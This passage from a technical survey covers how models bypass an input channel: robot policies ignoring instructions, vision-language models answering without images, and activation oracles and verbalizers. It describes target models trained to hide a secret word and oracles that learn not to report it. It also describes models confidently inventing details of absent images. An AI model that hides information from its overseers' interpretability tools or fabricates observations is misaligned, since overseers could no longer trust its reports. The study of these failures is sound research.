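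Label shuffling requires arbitrary labels. Yin and colleagues give the example of a system that suggests medication from a patient's symptoms and adapts to the patient's history. Nobody can assign prescriptions to symptoms at random, so the system may memorize the training patients and ignore the histories. Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava (2021), in *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness*, add that label shuffling doesn't work for regression, where the answer is a quantity rather than a class number.

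#### Charging for memorized information

For such cases, Yin and colleagues make memorization expensive. A network that solves every task without examples must store facts about each task in its weights, while a network that reads the examples can get those facts from them. They treat each weight as a random draw from a bell curve with a learned mean and spread, and train with

loss = −log q(y | x, D, θ) + β · KL(q(θ) ‖ r(θ)),

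where q(θ) is the learned distribution of the weights and r(θ) is a fixed standard bell curve. Information stored in the weights moves q away from r and raises the second term, and β sets the price. The charge leaves out the weights that adapt to the examples, so the model can still learn a complicated way of reading them.

They also tried penalizing the information in the network's internal signal about x instead of in its weights, but this sometimes failed. Their explanation is that the network can compute the answer first and then send only the answer through the restricted signal, which takes few bits. The weights would still have to store the whole function that produces the answer, so the penalty on weights can't be avoided this way.

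The researchers tested two meta-learning methods. MAML adjusts a network's weights to the examples by gradient descent, and conditional neural processes (CNPs) condense the examples into a summary vector. On the 15 new objects, penalizing information stored in the weights cut MAML's mean squared error from 5.39 to 2.26 and the CNP's from 8.48 to 2.89. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, reduced the CNP's error only to 6.86.

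The largest gain was on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters. With fixed labels, 20 classes and one example of each, MAML's accuracy rose from 7.8%, close to the 5% expected from guessing, to 83.3%. On MiniImagenet, a set of photographs, with five classes and one example of each, it rose from 26.3% to 43.6%, not far above the 41.1% of a simple method that picks the class of the most similar example.

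In the rotation task, models that memorized had lower training error than models that used the examples. Choosing the model with the lowest training error would therefore have selected one that fails on new objects. The penalty weight β also needs tuning, because a low β permits memorization and a high β leaves the network with too little information to do the task.

Pan and colleagues propose a different extra term, which pushes apart the summaries or adapted weights that the model computes for different tasks. They report accuracy gains of about 36% on Omniglot. When applied to summaries, the term rewards the model for making them different but not for using them, so a model could in principle satisfy it and still answer from the new input alone.

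### Robot policies that ignore the instruction

Robot data have the same weakness as fixed labels. An operator usually demonstrates one task many times in one setting. As a result, Lian and colleagues note, the instruction is almost always "open the cabinet" when a cabinet is in view. Xu and colleagues give the example of a visible drawer, where the instruction is probably to open or close it. Whether the drawer is already open usually shows which. Smaller differences, such as a camera moved between recording sessions, can also reveal the task.

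In LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark, counting the tasks per scene can predict how well a policy will do without instructions. The benchmark has four suites of ten tasks. In the Object, Spatial and Long suites, each scene has only one task, so H(Z|X) is zero. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks share a scene. If they are equally common, H(Z|X) is 3.3 bits, and a policy without instructions should succeed at most about 10% of the time.

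Lian and colleagues trained a model without instructions. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) and *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested models that had been trained with instructions by giving them an empty instruction. The table gives success rates without an instruction. With the correct instruction, each of these models reached at least 83% on every suite for which the table has a figure.

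| Model | Study | Object | Spatial | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without instructions | Lian and colleagues | 99.6% | 90.2% | 86.0% | 9.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Fang and colleagues | 98.2% | 83.2% | 85.0% | 10.0% |
| π0 | Fang and colleagues | 26.8% | 28.0% | 15.6% | 3.4% |
| π0.5 | Fang and colleagues | 56.6% | 68.2% | 71.6% | 10.2% |
| π0.5 | Grant and colleagues | 31.6% | 55.0% | 56.6% | 5.8% |
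| X-VLA | Grant and colleagues | 60.0% | 48.0% | 28.0% | 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Grant and colleagues | 70.0% | – | 67.0% | 0.0% |

No model scored above about 10% on Goal, as expected from the count. Scores in the other columns vary much more, and the two results for π0.5 on Object differ by 25 points, so the exact figures depend on the test setup.

A model's success rate can fall when the instruction is removed even if the model wasn't using what the instruction said. On Object, the scene is enough to identify the task, but π0 succeeded only 26.8% of the time without an instruction, perhaps because an empty instruction was unfamiliar. SmolVLA is a clearer case. Grant and colleagues found that it completed 89.2% of Object episodes with the correct instruction but none of 500 with an empty one. Yet SmolVLA was one of the models in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* that kept to the scene's original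 task when the instruction named a different object, so what the instruction said barely affected where it went.

#### Wrong and negated instructions

An instruction for a different task is a better test than an empty one, provided the researchers record what the robot does instead. Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that pairs LIBERO's scene layouts with instructions for other feasible tasks. Averaged over its four suites, OpenVLA-OFT did the requested task in 0.4% of episodes and the scene's original task in 78.6%. The figures were 13.2% and 60.9% for π0.5, and 9.6% and 45.0% for π0.

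The models may have failed partly because they had not been trained on the new tasks. To test this, the researchers removed the original target object from the scenes of one suite, CF-Spatial, and gave the same instructions. Average success for the three models rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. The original object had therefore caused some failures on tasks the models could sometimes do, although they still failed most of the time without it.

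Grant and colleagues gave other models instructions that named the wrong object. X-VLA still succeeded in 60% to 90% of episodes on Object but only 4% to 10% on Goal. GR00T N1.5 succeeded in 50% of episodes on Object, 47% on Long and none on Goal. As with empty instructions, the models did best with wrong instructions where the scene identified the task.

In the same study, π0.5 completed LIBERO tasks in 29 of 30 runs (96.7%) when the instruction began with "do not", compared with 26 of 30 (86.7%) with the normal instruction. The increase means little with so few runs, but the model clearly did not follow the negation. It still needed the words that named the task, since an empty instruction cut its success on Goal from 92.6% to 5.8%. It may have used those words to select a familiar behavior without using the "not", which it had little need to learn in training.

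Grant and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the late layers of each model that takes instructions. The probe classified prompts into categories such as correct, empty and negated with over 99% accuracy. They conclude that the models encode the prompt even though their behavior is largely invariant to it. That invariance holds only for some combinations of model and task suite. Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 96.0% of the time on Object, but π0.5's success rate on the same suite fell from 91.0% to 31.6%. The probe's task was also fairly easy, since an empty prompt obviously differs from a full sentence. Its accuracy shows that information about the prompt reached the late layers, but not that the models understood the request.

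#### When the instruction overrides the camera

The opposite failure comes from the same kind of data. If the soup is in the same place in every demonstration, the model can learn where to reach from the words "pick up the soup" without finding the soup in the image. A team can check for this by reversing the prediction and trying to predict the object's position from the instruction.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching*, from November 2026, tested six models on five tasks from LIBERO Object after swapping the positions of the requested object and another object. Five models closed the gripper almost exclusively at the requested object's old position, where the other object now stood. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. This test alone doesn't establish whether the scene or the instruction determined where the arm went. The test with a changed request showed that the π models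 were following the instruction.

In π0.5 the instruction can influence the action in two ways. Image features can first combine with the object's name, which helps to locate the object, or the action part can read the instruction directly. The researchers blocked each path in turn. By a stricter count, the normal model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the path through the image reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct path raised it to 64. So the model could partly locate the object, but the direct path made the arm return to the object's old position. With the objects in their original places, the model still succeeded in 199 of 200 episodes when the direct path was blocked, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem.

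Grant and colleagues found that π0.5's internal states are similarly tied to specific locations. When they copied the states from one task into a run of another, the robot repeated the first task's movements in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. On a real arm, they recorded the states and then moved the object by 10 to 15 cm. The arm went to the old position in all 50 trials when they copied in the recorded states, but went to the new position when they didn't. A policy can therefore store fixed coordinates and still adjust to small changes.

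### Comparing the repairs

Adding data can supply the ambiguity that the original set lacks. The other repairs leave the data unchanged and are attempts to make the model rely more on the instruction.

#### Counterfactual data

Counterfactual data pair a familiar scene with a different instruction and the matching action, much as label shuffling pairs a familiar image with a different label. Grant and colleagues cite CAST, which adds counterfactual language labels to existing robot datasets. LIBERO Goal gives an idea of what such data can achieve. Its demonstrations already pair one scene with ten tasks, and Lian and colleagues' standard model learned to do the requested task almost every time.

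The benefit may not spread to other scenes. Fang and colleagues found that π0.5 scored 98.0% on Goal with the correct instruction, but only 13.2% on the new requests in LIBERO-CF. New data should therefore cover the scenes in which the robot must choose, and should vary the positions of the objects so that the model doesn't learn to treat an instruction as a location. Lian and colleagues call collecting ambiguous scenes the fundamental solution, but note that collecting or relabeling data at scale is expensive.

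#### Scrubbing visual cues

*When Listening Becomes Easier* proposes *task scrubbing*, which makes the task harder to infer from the image during training. A classifier learns to predict the task from the visual features, while the image encoder learns to produce features that make the classifier fail. The image's clues about the task keep changing, so the instruction becomes a more reliable signal than the image.

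The researchers tested scrubbing on two LIBERO Spatial tasks, using camera angles that contradicted the instruction. It raised π0's success from 0% to 48% and reduced the share of episodes in which π0 followed the camera angle instead of the instruction from 99% to 0%. When the angle and instruction agreed, π0's success was 70% before scrubbing and 69% after. SmolVLA's success on the contradictory angles rose from 10% to 73%. For π0.5, average success on these angles rose from 0% to 28%, but one of three training runs still followed the angle about 90% of the time, and success with matching angles fell from 66% to 45%.

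Probes trained after scrubbing could still read the task from the visual features, so scrubbing changes which signal the model relies on without erasing the cue. The method needs task labels, and the researchers tested it only with pairs of tasks. They also chose the scrubbing strength for each model partly by that model's success on contradictory cues. A team that doesn't know which cue its model has learned can't tune the method this way and may get weaker results.

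A simpler alternative is to penalize attention to the image. This worked for the SmolVLA models, but π0 still followed the camera angle in 68% of episodes.

#### Rewarding what only the instruction supplies

LangForce, the method of Lian and colleagues, adds a reward for actions that reveal the instruction. With x as the image, z as the instruction and y as the action, the reward is

log [p(y | x, z) / p(y | x)] = log p(z | x, y) − log p(z | x).

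The right-hand side is large if the instruction is much easier to guess from the image and the action together than from the image alone. It is zero if the policy acts the same way whatever the instruction.

The first term on the right of the formula is never above zero, so the reward can't exceed −log p(z | x). If four instructions are equally likely in a scene, the limit is 2 bits. If the image makes one instruction 99% certain, the limit for that instruction is about 0.015 bits. The reward can therefore strengthen the signal from ambiguous scenes, but it can't help if the data contain no such scenes.

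In practice, LangForce estimates the reward with learned tokens that collect information for the part of the model that produces actions. The tokens used for this estimate depend on the image but not the instruction, so they can't contain any information about the instruction that isn't already in the image. The measured gains may therefore have a different cause than the formula suggests.

On SimplerEnv, a simulation that looks different from the training data, LangForce raised success from 55.2% to 66.5%. The new tokens alone accounted for 2.3 points of that gain. On the 24 simulated tabletop tasks, it raised success from 47.8% to 52.6%. A real robot that had to pick one of four vegetables improved from 71 to 97 successes in 120 trials. None of these tests uses an image that conflicts with the instruction, so better motor control could explain part of the gains.

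*APT* made a more direct comparison on LIBERO-PRO, which changes either the instruction or the object positions. On Spatial with changed instructions, LangForce succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 1% for π0.5. On Goal with moved objects, LangForce succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 38% for π0.5. *APT* suggests that LangForce relies so heavily on language that it adapts poorly to a new layout. The two models also differ in architecture and earlier training, so the reward may not be the only reason their results differ.

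*APT*'s own method first trains the action part on images and actions without instructions, then adds language. Its best version averaged 27% across these tests, compared with 14% for LangForce and 11% for π0.5. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* found a trade-off here too, with *APT* reaching the requested object more often than π0.5 after the instruction changed (50.1% against 44.6%), but less often after the object moved (54.9% against 62.6%).

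#### Contrasting predictions at run time

Fang and colleagues leave the trained model as it is and exaggerate the effect of the instruction when the robot acts. Their method, *counterfactual action guidance* (CAG), predicts one action without the instruction, y₀, and one with it, y₁, and then carries out

y = y₀ + ω (y₁ − y₀).

Setting ω = 1 gives the ordinary policy. Suppose the model would move 10 cm to the left without an instruction and 2 cm to the left with one, a difference of 8 cm. With ω = 1.5, the result is −10 + 1.5 × 8 = 2, so the model moves 2 cm to the right.

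On LIBERO-CF, CAG raised π0.5's success on the requested task from 13.2% to 16.8%, or to 21.7% when a separately trained model supplied y₀. The share of episodes in which the robot did the scene's original task fell by much more, from 60.9% to 43.5%, or to 36.2% with the separate model. CAG is therefore better at stopping the wrong behavior than at producing the right one. It has nothing to exaggerate if the instruction makes no difference to the prediction. This may be why OpenVLA-OFT, which neglected the instruction most, reached only 2.1% success even with the separate model.

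CAG also strengthens any unwanted learned behavior that the instruction triggers. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, it reduced π0.5's success on the original LIBERO tasks from 96.7% to 87.7%. When the alphabet soup had been moved, the model reached it in 21 of 50 episodes without CAG and in 5 with it. Most of the other attempts went to the soup's old location.

The paper's alternative, *pathway-separated guidance*, amplifies the effect of the path from instruction to action that locates the named object in the image, and subtracts the effect of the direct path. On LIBERO-PRO Object with moved objects, it raised π0.5's success from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success with CAG was 16.4%. Success on the original tasks fell only slightly, to 95.2%. On three suites of LIBERO-CF, where the instruction changes instead, the two methods raised success about equally, from 12.3% to 18.2% and 17.9%. The method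 needs a model that can already find the object by name. For the barbecue sauce, π0.5's attention barely favored the right object, and neither amplifying the first path nor suppressing the direct one helped the robot reach it.

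## Testing how much can be answered without the channel

A *partial-input baseline* measures how well a model can answer without one of its inputs. Leaving out the channel shows how well the model can answer from the other inputs alone. This also works for derived channels, because the baseline predicts the answer rather than the channel's content.

The easier way to run this test is to withhold the channel from an existing model and score its answers. A high score shows that this model can answer without the channel. A low score is harder to interpret, because the missing input may make the model refuse to answer or may confuse it, as an empty instruction seems to have done with SmolVLA.

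A team can also train a new model that never receives the channel, as Lian and colleagues did with robot instructions. The channel's absence at test time then matches the model's training, and the model can learn to make full use of its other inputs. A high score shows that the task permits a shortcut, though the new model may use cues that the original never learned. If the score is low, a shortcut may still exist, because the new model may have been too small or trained too briefly to find it.

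Neither version shows what the original model does when the channel is present. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions about photographs correctly with the photograph and 60% without it. The baseline is the same for both, even if one uses the photograph only when the question gives no clue to the answer and the other uses it every time.

Withholding a derived channel also takes away computation. A language model that may not write out its reasoning has fewer steps in which to work on the problem, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show that the content of the reasoning mattered. (For latent tokens, researchers can compare with blank "pause" tokens, which keep the extra steps but carry no content.)

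### Comparing the score with chance

A baseline's accuracy means little until one knows what guessing would achieve. Suppose a model answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly with the image and 50% without it. It seems to keep 71% of its accuracy, but a coin would also get 50%. A better measure is

share kept = (accuracy without the channel − chance) / (accuracy with the channel − chance),

which is zero in this example. Chance here should mean the best score a model can get without any input. If 60% of the answers are "yes", it is 60%.

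Accuracy also misses smaller effects, since a question may make the right answer more likely without making it the model's first choice. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the log probability of the correct answer after the real question, without the image, with its log probability after only "What is the answer?" For Ovis2.5-2B, a small vision-language model, the questions in MMMU-Pro, a college-level benchmark, raised the log probability by 1.20 on average, roughly a threefold increase in probability. The questions in VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, lowered it by 0.41.

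### Origins in language and vision tests

*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces such tests to work on *natural language inference*. In this task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, researchers found that models shown only the hypothesis could predict many of the labels from the way people had written the sentences. For example, if writers often produce a contradiction by adding "not", a model can label the hypothesis without reading the premise.

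Between 2016 and 2018, other researchers found a similar problem in visual question answering, where models could reach high accuracy with little use of the image. If most bananas in a dataset are yellow, a model can usually answer a question about a banana's color without seeing the picture. Specialists in educational testing had described related flaws in exams for people, such as a correct option that is longer than the others.

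### Removing the images from current benchmarks

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, ran the test on four leading models of 2025: GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They used three general benchmarks (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three medical or biological ones (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM). They removed the images or video frames without telling the models, and kept the prompts, which still referred to an image.

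Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their original accuracy on average. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest on the medical ones. These ratios are not corrected for chance, which makes them look larger. GPT-5.1 answered 877 of the 2,000 questions in MedXpertQA-MM correctly without images, or 43.9%, compared with 65.5% with them, a ratio of 67%. Each question has five options, so guessing would give 20%, and the model kept 52% of its above-chance accuracy. The correction matters even more for VQA-RAD, whose test questions are all yes-or-no.

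Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them, but other figures in their paper are inconsistent with this. Gemini-3-Pro answered 37.9% of MedXpertQA-MM correctly without images and 77.8% with them, a gain of 39.9 points.

The models often described the missing images in detail, which the paper calls a *mirage*. Gemini-3-Pro, when asked for the number on a license plate in a photograph that did not exist, answered "BYR 3342" and said it was a Texas plate. On a separate set of 200 questions without images, the models gave confident answers of this kind more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt included an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models gave such answers 90% to 100% of the time. A detailed description of an image is therefore poor evidence that the model used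 one.

#### Silent removal and an instruction to guess

The way researchers withhold the image affects the score. On three benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 both by removing the image silently and by telling it that the image was missing and asking for its best guess. Its accuracy was lower on all three when it was told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did better with silent removal in 23 subject categories, better with the instruction to guess in 5, and equally well in 2.

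The paper suggests that the model works in two different ways. When it behaves as if an image were present, it may use patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when asked to guess. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the extra instruction also asked the model to explain its choice, and the paper compares the two prompts on only one model. The result still matters to benchmark developers, who often ask a model to guess in order to find questions that don't need the image. A baseline is meant to show how much can be answered without the channel, so it makes sense to try both prompts and report the higher score.

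#### A text-only model for chest X-rays

Asadi and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that can't process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it did better than all the leading image-reading models they compared it with, and better than radiologists by more than 10% on average.

This shows that a model that has learned the patterns in ReXVQA's text can answer many of the questions from the text alone, but not that the other models got their answers that way. The small model had also been trained on questions from the same source, while the radiologists presumably hadn't practiced on them.

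#### Later models

*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 vision-language models on 19,004 samples from ten kinds of visual question. The models answered without relevant visual evidence in 57.3% to 75.0% of cases. These figures measure how often a model answered when it should have held back, so they can't be compared with the 70% to 80% of accuracy in *Mirage*.

Training can reduce this behavior. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a method that cut the rate of unsupported answers across ten base models from 45–88% to 3–18%. The trained models no longer answered when the image was blank, but some still answered when given the wrong image from the right field, such as another patient's scan. The models also declined some questions that came with a valid image.

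Training a model to decline when the image is missing makes the no-image baseline less useful. The model will score close to zero without an image, but it could still answer from the text whenever a plausible image is attached.

### Finding out which part gives the answer away

A team can withhold more than one input to locate the shortcut. Wang and colleagues did this with 7,706 multiple-choice questions from six medical datasets, averaging results over 13 configurations of openly available models. They also built MedQA-MM, a subset of 1,000 questions from which they tried to remove the shortcuts. The table gives accuracy on both sets.

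| What the model received | All six datasets | MedQA-MM |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63% | 26.59% |
| Question and options | 53.96% | 5.21% |
| Image and options | 43.84% | 28.47% |
| Options only | 29.71% | 12.33% |

Random guessing would give about 22% accuracy on the full set. The models kept 79% of their above-chance accuracy without the image and 19% with the options alone.

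Some questions seem to be answerable from either the question text or the image. Adding the text to the options raised accuracy by 24 points, and adding the image raised it by 14. Adding both raised it by 33 points, less than the sum of 38. When either source is enough, a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used.

The researchers also trained two small models to exploit the text and tested them on 3,743 held-out questions. The first received only the options and features such as their length and the name of the dataset, and it answered 38.1% correctly. The second also received the question and answered 53.8% correctly. On questions from AMBOSS, a medical study platform, the second model reached 87.8% without an image.

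Answer length was one of the cues. In the MedThinkVQA dataset, the correct option was the single longest of five in 38.5% of questions, almost twice the rate expected by chance.

#### Whether models use the shortcut when the image is present

To find out whether a model relies on a cue, researchers have to change the cue and keep the image. Wang and colleagues lengthened one or two wrong options in each of 306 questions so that the correct option was no longer the longest. They left the image, the question and the correct option unchanged. Accuracy fell by an average of 6.6 points across 17 model configurations. The models chose the lengthened options 9.5 points more often and the other wrong options 2.9 points less often, as one would expect if they favored longer options. The new wording may also have made some wrong options more plausible.

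The effect varied widely across models. GPT-5.4 lost 1.8 points, which is small enough to be noise, while Qwen3.5-2B lost 10.7. All the models answered the same 306 pairs of questions, so they had the same cue available but depended on it to different degrees.

Ben-Levi and colleagues looked inside the models for signs that they relied on text. They labeled a response "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if, without the image, the model said it couldn't answer. They then trained probes to predict these labels from the model's internal states. Probes on the states with the image did better than a classifier given only the response. Probes on the difference between the states with and without the image did best, reaching 97% for Ovis on VQA-RAD.

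That last figure is less impressive than it seems, because the label also comes from comparing the model's behavior with and without the image. The labels are also uncertain, since a model that uses the image may give the same answer as one that uses the text. The researchers hypothesize that some of these responses come directly from patterns in the text and others from an internal representation of an image that isn't there, which they say still needs testing by intervention.

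#### Filtering the questions

One remedy is to delete the questions that models can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues removed every question from three benchmarks that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left only 23% to 26% of the questions and changed the ranking of the models on two of the benchmarks.

Not all of the deleted questions contained a shortcut. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), so this procedure would delete almost half of a benchmark even if its text contained no clues to the answers.

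The filter also tends to keep questions whose text suggests a wrong answer. This may be why GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Asadi and colleagues advise using the filtered scores only to compare the models used for the filtering.

MedQA-MM shows similar signs. Guessing would give between 20% and 26% on its three source datasets, but accuracy with the question and options alone was 5.21%. If the question text were merely uninformative, accuracy would have been near chance. Adding the question text to the image and options also lowered accuracy by 1.9 points. An AI judge partly blamed misleading question text for 32 of 300 wrong answers. In a separate review of 70 errors, medical experts traced 36 to failures of vision or reasoning and 29 to problems with the question or data.

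Filtering made the text less useful as a shortcut, but models given every input did little better than guessing on the filtered test. Wang and colleagues call the subset "shortcut-mitigated, not shortcut-free".

### Applying the test to tools that describe activations

Some researchers use one language model to describe what is going on inside another. The describing model, or *verbalizer*, receives *activations*, the numbers that the *target model* computes internally as it reads a text. It also receives a question, such as "What is the user's goal?", and answers in words. The activations are the channel, but the verbalizer can also answer directly from what it learned in training. A fluent and correct answer may therefore have little to do with what the target model computed.

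*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two such methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without further training, while LIT first trains the model to answer questions about activations. For comparison, the researchers gave an ordinary copy of the same model the original text and the question, but no activations. The questions came from earlier studies and asked for facts such as a country's currency.

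With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the text-only model both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral 8B, the text-only model averaged 68%, ahead of LIT at 61% and Patchscopes at 27%. These questions therefore can't show whether a verbalizer reveals anything about the target model that the input text doesn't.

The verbalizers could still have been using the activations, since they had not seen the text and needed some way to learn which country the question was about. They may have recovered the text from the activations and then answered from their own knowledge, a process called *text inversion*. To check whether this was possible, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations and passed its output to an ordinary language model. This pipeline matched LIT on most of the six question types.

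#### Teaching only one model the facts

A good control needs facts that the target model has learned and the verbalizer has not. Li and colleagues invented people with attributes such as a favorite food and a country of origin, and fine-tuned the target model on their biographies. They checked that the target had learned the facts and that a model without this fine-tuning couldn't answer correctly. If a verbalizer that was also not trained on the biographies could answer when given the target's activations, the information would have to come from the target.

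They also ran the control in reverse, teaching the facts to the verbalizer but not to the target. A faithful verbalizer should then fail, because the target doesn't contain the facts. The table averages accuracy over the six attributes.

| Who had learned the facts | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0% | 0% |
| Both models | 35% | 24% |
| Verbalizer only | 37% | 27% |

The verbalizers did no worse when the target model had learned no facts about the people. They evidently extracted a name from the activations and supplied the rest themselves.

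The zeros in the top row are weaker evidence. When both models had learned the facts, a linear probe on the target's activations identified the right attribute only about 25% of the time, from at most ten possible answers, so the activations may have contained little of the information. The top row also comes from a version of the data with more possible answers, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other two.

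A milder version of the control used real attributes that fitted each person's name, such as a likely country of origin. LIT named the right country 72% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the attributes before training the target. Given activations from this target, the verbalizers output the original attributes more often than the shuffled ones it had learned.

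#### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is a verbalizer with broader training. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples. The oracles had to use activations to answer questions about a model's instructions, classify texts, and predict the words before or after a passage.

The researchers then tested the oracles on information that was absent from the input text. In one test, each of 20 target models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that inspected a model's internals. Neither text inversion nor general knowledge readily explains this result, because the prompts didn't contain the word. An oracle can thus get some information from activations.

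*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports less encouraging results. On topics censored in Chinese models, the oracle's answers came mostly from its own earlier training. When it had to explain why a model had changed course in its reasoning, its correct answers mostly restated nearby keywords. An online post about these experiments, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, adds that the oracle answered questions on censored topics more readily when it received no activations. Withholding the activations is the simplest partial-input baseline, and anyone using an oracle can run it before trusting an answer.

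Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to improve oracle training, for example by supplying activations from more layers. The oracles became much easier to use but only marginally more capable. They also note that text inversion makes oracles hard to evaluate, and they released AObench, a set of tests for oracles.

#### Oracles that learn to leave something out

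An oracle can also fail to report information that its channel contains. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained target models to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", while giving hints about it. An oracle trained on the activations of the model hiding "leaf" became especially bad at finding that word, though one might expect the training to help.

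The effect was clearest for target models that gave helpful hints and had trained only on the word game. An oracle trained on the original model, before that model had learned any secret, named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret word did so 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret word 35% of the time. When a target model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

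A probe could still identify the hidden word from the oracle's internal states, so the information had reached the oracle. Removing the oracle's learned changes from layers 18 to 23 restored much of the word's probability, so the problem was in how the oracle turned its internal states into an answer.

The oracle probably learned to ignore the word's trace because the trace was present throughout training but never helped answer a training question, and reporting it would usually have been wrong. A baseline without activations would not reveal this failure, because the same oracle still reads other words from the activations.

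The study covers one base model and five words. For target models that refused to discuss their secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

#### Reducing invented content

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, try to make invented details easier to spot by splitting the task in two. One model reconstructs the source text from a single activation without seeing any question. A separate model then answers questions using only this reconstruction. A person can read the reconstruction and see whether a wrong answer was already in it. (By contrast, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a second model to rebuild the activation from its description.)

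The method, AVPO, generates several reconstructions of each text and trains the first model to prefer the better ones. A good reconstruction preserves the main point, the details, and the names and numbers. Names and numbers that don't occur in the source lower the score, which discourages the model from inventing them.

On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the best version correctly answered 62.5% of questions about the main point and 62.3% of questions about details, compared with 45.4% and 53.1% for the strongest earlier method. Zhao and colleagues also report that AVPO produced made-up patient names far less often when describing clinical summaries, which were not in its training data.

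However, after four rounds of this training, 37% of the best version's reconstructions consisted largely of repeated phrases, up from 1.5% beforehand. The same AI model also judged both the training examples and the final answers, so some of the gain may reflect what that model tends to rate highly.

AVPO is also designed for a narrower task than an activation oracle. It reconstructs the text that the model has just read, so by Li and colleagues' standard even a perfect reconstruction would reveal nothing that the text didn't already contain. It could show that an activation preserves a person's name, but it isn't designed to report other information the target model holds about that person.

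## Ablating the channel in a trained model

To test whether a trained model uses its channel, researchers change what the model receives through it, keep everything else the same, and see whether the answers change. A partial-input baseline can't show this, because it only measures how well a model can do without the channel.

### The procedure

To test the photograph system, a team would first run it normally and save every note and answer, then rerun only the answering part on the same photographs and questions, making one change at a time.

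1. **Delete the note.** If the answers stay the same, the model didn't need the note. If they get worse, it needed something about the note, but this could be the content, the mere presence of a note, or the extra computation that a longer input allows.
2. **Use the same note for every photograph.** A constant note reveals nothing about the particular photograph. If accuracy holds up, the model needed at most the presence of a note.
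3. **Use noise** that matches real notes in length or, for internal vectors, in size. If noise lowers accuracy but a constant note doesn't, the model needs content of a familiar kind, whether or not it fits the photograph.
4. **Use another photograph's note.** This note is as natural and specific as the original, but wrong. The other photograph should have a different correct answer, because if both answers are "yes", an unchanged answer shows nothing.
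5. **Supply oracle content**, here a correct note from a person. If accuracy rises, the answering part can use a good note, and the weakness lies in the notes that the system writes.
6. **Restore the original note and remove the photograph.** If accuracy stays high, the note and the question are enough. The note must be the one the system wrote while it could still see the photograph.

A replacement has to change every copy of the content. Language models keep internal states for the text they have already processed, and the states of later words can retain information from earlier ones. *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (2026) describes an experiment in which several roles share a conversation but keep their reasoning private. Replacing one role's private reasoning made another role's output less likely, even though the public text stayed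 the same, because the internal states of the public text carried traces of the private reasoning. When the researchers blocked that path, the replacement made no difference in any of 13,734 comparisons. A team that replaces a note should therefore recompute everything that comes after it.

The table shows how to read the main combinations of results. Each change is relative to the model's normal accuracy.

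| Channel deleted | Another example's content | Oracle content | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little change | Little change | Little change | The model bypasses the channel |
| Large fall | Little change | Little change | The model needs the channel's presence but not its content |
| Any result | Little change | Large gain | The model can use good content but doesn't produce it |
| Large fall | Large fall | Little change or a gain | The model uses the content and can't do without it |
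| Little change | Large fall | Little change or a gain | The model follows the content when it is there but can manage without it |
| Any result | Any result | Large fall | The replacement is probably faulty, for example in the wrong format |

Swapping notes between examples can make a collapsed channel look like a bypass. The notes in a collapsed channel are nearly identical, so swapping them changes almost nothing, even if the model can use the channel. Supplying correct (oracle) notes helps tell the two cases apart. In the rotation puzzles of Viveiros and colleagues, only the test with correct tokens showed that LanteRn could use them.

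Removing x tests whether the channel's content is enough by itself. A model can rely on its channel and still need x, so a drop in performance without x does not show that the model bypasses the channel.

### Diagnosing RoT and DLR-SFT

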